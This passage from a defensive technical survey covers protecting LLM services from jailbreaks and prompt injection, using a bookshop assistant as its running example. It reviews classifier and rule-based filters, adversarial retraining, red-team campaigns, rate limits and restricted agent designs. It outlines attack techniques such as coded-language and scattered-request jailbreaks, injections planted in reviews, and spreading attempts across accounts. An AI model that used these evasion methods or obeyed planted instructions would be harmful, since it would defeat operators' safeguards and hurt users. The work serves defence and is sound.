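Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack. The study assumes the operator can recognise a jailbroken reply after sending it, and describes the approach as suited to threats where a few failures do little damage. It suits a bookshop that can tolerate a few spoilers while it writes a rule, but not a service that might reveal how to make a weapon.

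### Automatic rules and gated retraining

In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, Slater (2025) automated the whole response. A GPT-4o judge reads each reply before the user receives it. When the judge finds a reply harmful, the system withholds it and GPT-4 Turbo writes a new input rule, either a regular expression or a reference text with a similarity threshold.

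The attack success rate averaged 0.27% over five runs, but Slater acknowledges that this low rate is mainly due to the judge. To measure the rules' contribution separately, Slater froze the 159 rules the system had learned from 260 harmful requests. They blocked 178 of 260 new harmful requests (68.5%) and 6 of 260 benign ones (2.3%). The rules take 11 to 15 milliseconds, whereas the judge takes about a second, so they save time even though they miss nearly a third of the attacks.

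The 68.5% figure would probably be lower against an adaptive attacker. All the harmful requests were plain and came from a single public set, and none of the seven experiments included an attacker that revised its inputs.

The false alarms are a bigger problem for the bookshop, which would wrongly block about 2,300 requests a month at that rate. The published design checks a new rule's format before activating it, but doesn't test it on benign requests first. One learned rule matched phrases like "avoid detection", which a customer might easily use to describe a thriller's plot.

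SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the summary of a 2026 talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a training loop that tests each new version of a detector before release. Attacking agents keep generating new inputs for the live detector. Confirmed misses go into its next round of training, along with legitimate prompts that it wrongly blocked. A new version ships only if recall holds and false positives stay within a budget. The summary shows what one team does, but it contains no results to show how well the loop works. It also mentions the practical difficulty that people have to sort genuine findings from false ones when machines produce them in bulk.

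### When more attack data hurts

Training on every successful attack can leave new weaknesses. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, as an agent. They turned successful attacks from RL-Hammer, which had converged on two templates, into examples of safe behaviour and added these to a training set of static injections. They then fine-tuned the model on the combined set and tested it on AgentDojo.

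After training, the model was better at resisting the kinds of attack in its training data. However, the attack success rate for one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 61.9% to 49.5%.

Damianakis and Psounis cite this result as the effect of adding the clustered attacks. But they compare the model before and after all of the training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the RL-Hammer attacks from that of the static ones. Training also helped on average, lowering the ASR across the unseen static attacks from 33.3% to 19.6% and the success rate of an evolutionary search from 57.5% to 40.0%. A release test based only on averages would have passed this model on security and missed the family that got worse, so the recall limit should apply to each technique separately.

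The experiment that Zorz described gives more direct evidence because it compared two collections of attacks, and the larger one produced the weaker defence. Training can also miss some of the places where an attack can appear. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic reported that training one model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

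He and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to reward the attacker for variety. A language model summarises how each injection disguises its instruction, and the attacker earns a bonus if the strategies already on record don't explain the new one. After five phases of training, defenders trained with this bonus had an ASR of 20% on an unseen family, compared with 25% without it. This is weak evidence, because in the first phase the run with the bonus had an ASR 30 points higher than the run without it.

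Their other remedy worked better. It trains the model to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request. With this reasoning added to the fine-tuning, the average ASR on unseen static attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%, and the model regained some of its lost usefulness. The evolutionary search still succeeded in 27.5% of cases.

PIPETTE, a later system from researchers at the same universities, combines both ideas. Zorz reports that attackers with about 250 tries broke at most 10% of 40 difficult cases, and that the trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original model.

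### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tried to get broad training data by starting from written rules instead of past attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of each kind, which are then translated, paraphrased and wrapped in known jailbreaks. The examples are used to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it midway.

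Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many legitimate requests.

The deployment figures come from a later version, which faced automated tests instead of that campaign. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of production traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An operator shouldn't combine the prototype's 3,000 hours with the later version's 0.38%, because no single system achieved both.

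One apparently successful attack on the prototype resulted from a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking text, or get the model to answer in coded language that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks.

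The new system uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the input. To save computing, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes as input numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply.

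Red-teamers attacked each version. A "high-risk" discovery is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | High-risk discoveries | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
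| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a newer implementation of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate isn't 0.38%. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and made one high-risk discovery, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail.

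The saving in compute is very large, but the gain in security over the earlier versions is less certain. One discovery in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 observed for the first system. The versions also guarded different models. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside that programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort.

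The bookshop can copy the two-stage design but not the probe, because a hosted model doesn't expose its internal numbers. The final system's probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so the first stage could flag many legitimate messages without refusing them.

### Making it harder to adapt

Some defences try to limit the attacker's attempts or feedback, regardless of the attack's content. Few published experiments measure how well these defences work against adaptive attackers, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

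**Rate limits.** Damianakis and Psounis's results suggest that allowing only one attempt would weaken the trained attackers CtH and PIMiner but come nowhere near stopping them. Against Qwen3.6-35B, they broke 42.6% and 31.9% of scenarios on their first attempts, roughly half of what they achieved with 41 and 32 attempts. CtH had trained against other models, so a limit on this endpoint could not have affected its training. A limit does more against an attacker such as AutoPI, which has to learn during the run.

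Attackers can also spread their attempts over several accounts. If the bookshop suspends an account after five blocked messages, an attack that succeeds after 45 blocked messages needs ten accounts. Opening ten accounts is a nuisance if each requires a payment card, but almost no obstacle if each requires only an email address. But requiring a card would turn away customers who just want to browse.

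The limit should count blocked messages separately from ordinary ones, so that a customer with many questions doesn't get suspended. Even so, the same customers tend to set off repeated false alarms. If the filter blocks a customer's question about the missing ending of an audiobook, the customer will probably reword it and try again, which looks like an adaptive attack. After several blocks, it would be better to connect the customer to a member of staff than to suspend the account.

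Giving filter blocks and model refusals the same wording and delay hides which layer stopped an attack, but the attacker can still tell whether it worked. In *CAITLYN*'s test, an attacker that also had the rules often needed no more feedback than that. Identical responses also keep honest customers from learning what was wrong with their message, and they require slowing down quick blocks. A reference number would let staff find the rule responsible without revealing it to the sender.

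**Detection across requests and accounts.** An adaptive search usually leaves a series of similar messages. An operator can look for a cluster of blocked messages followed by a close variant that passed, even across different accounts, and send that variant for review. Damianakis and Psounis note that each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to catch the attacker.

Innocent customers can also send similar messages. When a popular thriller comes out, hundreds of them may ask about its ending in the same week. Comparing messages requires storing them, which customers may object to. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the filter also leaves no failures in the shop's logs. Comparing messages is therefore better for finding attacks to investigate than for blocking accounts automatically.

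### Limiting the damage

An operator can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit what a successful one can do. For browser agents, OpenAI advises users to stay logged out of websites unless the task requires an account, to give narrow instructions, and to check carefully when the agent asks them to confirm a purchase or an email. The bookshop can let its assistant fill a basket but not pay for it, and cap each order at five copies. Confirmations work only if people read them, so the shop should save them for actions that matter.

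CaMeL, a 2025 agent design, builds such restrictions into how the agent works. One model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before each tool call. He et al. place CaMeL among the designs in which the agent plans before acting, so that untrusted text can't redirect the plan.

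Suppose a customer asks the assistant to read the reviews of a thriller and put one copy in the basket if most are positive. The program fetches the reviews, has the second model classify each as positive or negative, and adds one copy if most are positive. A review that says to order forty copies has no effect on the program, because the program already specifies one, so the system doesn't have to recognise the attack.

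A planted review can still affect the answer. If it causes the second model to treat bad reviews as good, a book that most readers disliked ends up in the customer's basket. The design limits the damage to that one unwanted book, which the customer can remove.

This design works poorly when the steps of a task are in the untrusted text. For example, if a customer asks the assistant to follow the instructions in an email from a book club, the first model can't plan the steps. Damianakis and Psounis tested three other designs that restrict agents, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, and found that the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by 18 to 32 percentage points.

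A tester of CaMeL should look for tools that the rules don't cover and for harm that false data could do within a permitted plan. Rewriting the injection isn't a useful test, because the design doesn't depend on the injection's wording.

None of this stops a jailbreak, because the attacker makes the request and the plan carries it out. The closest equivalent for the bookshop is to remove endings from the data the assistant receives. That works for a new thriller, but the model may have learned the ending of a famous one in training.

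### A layered configuration

Corll's system normalises the text, applies a small linear classifier to every request, optionally runs a neural detector, applies pattern and policy rules, and then checks earlier turns of the conversation. The linear classifier took less than one millisecond, while the neural detector took a median of 49 milliseconds and sometimes more than 300. The bookshop could use a similar system.

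| Layer | Job | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Count requests and blocked messages for each account | Slow down, or offer a member of staff |
| Signatures | Catch copies of confirmed attacks | Block |
| Small learned detector | Screen messages, reviews and tool results | Send suspicious text to the next check |
| Larger detector | Read the suspicious text with the conversation so far | Block, or remove a review |
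| Model | Answer without access to endings or private data | Refuse where necessary |
| Tool rules | Check every action, whatever the text said | Ask the customer, or refuse |
| Output checks | Look for access keys and named killers | Withhold the reply |

In this configuration, signatures stop people who copy a known attack, catch fixed-form strings such as access keys in a reply, and cover a new finding until the learned detector's next update. A message that matches no signature still goes through every later check, because the lack of a match is very weak evidence that the message is safe.

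Each signature's record should list the finding behind it, an owner and an expiry date. When a signature expires, its owner can set it to flag requests without blocking them and see whether the other layers now catch the attack. Without expiry dates, the list of signatures and the number of false alarms tend to grow.

Many false alarms are acceptable from the small detector because it only passes the text it flags to the larger detector. The larger detector's false positive rate then largely determines how many customers get blocked.

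The operator should test the layers together as well as separately. Two detectors trained on similar data may miss the same attacks, so multiplying their miss rates could underestimate the share of attacks that get past both.

### When to test again

The intervals below would suit a small service like the bookshop. An endpoint that handles money or private records needs shorter ones.

| When | What to run |
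|---|---|
| Every day | The same few inputs, to reveal an unannounced change of model or filter |
| Before each rule or detector update | Saved attacks, reserved variants of each technique, and both ordinary and difficult benign requests |
| Every month | A fixed attack list with the filter on and off, and a review of false alarms and expired rules |
| Every three months | A new adaptive run, with a control that gets no feedback |
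| After a change of model, system prompt, tool or data source | The monthly test and a new adaptive run |
| Every year, and before adding a risky tool | Human testers who know how the defences work |

The tester should repeat each saved attack about ten times. If a saved attack starts working again after months of failure, the endpoint has usually changed, and the daily inputs help to date the change.

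The tester should keep the objectives and the number of attempts the same between adaptive runs, but should update the attacker model as better ones appear, because outsiders will use them too. When the tester replaces the model, both the old and the new attacker should run once against the same version of the endpoint. Otherwise, if the attack success rate rises from 20% to 35%, the owner won't know whether the filter got worse or the attacker got better.
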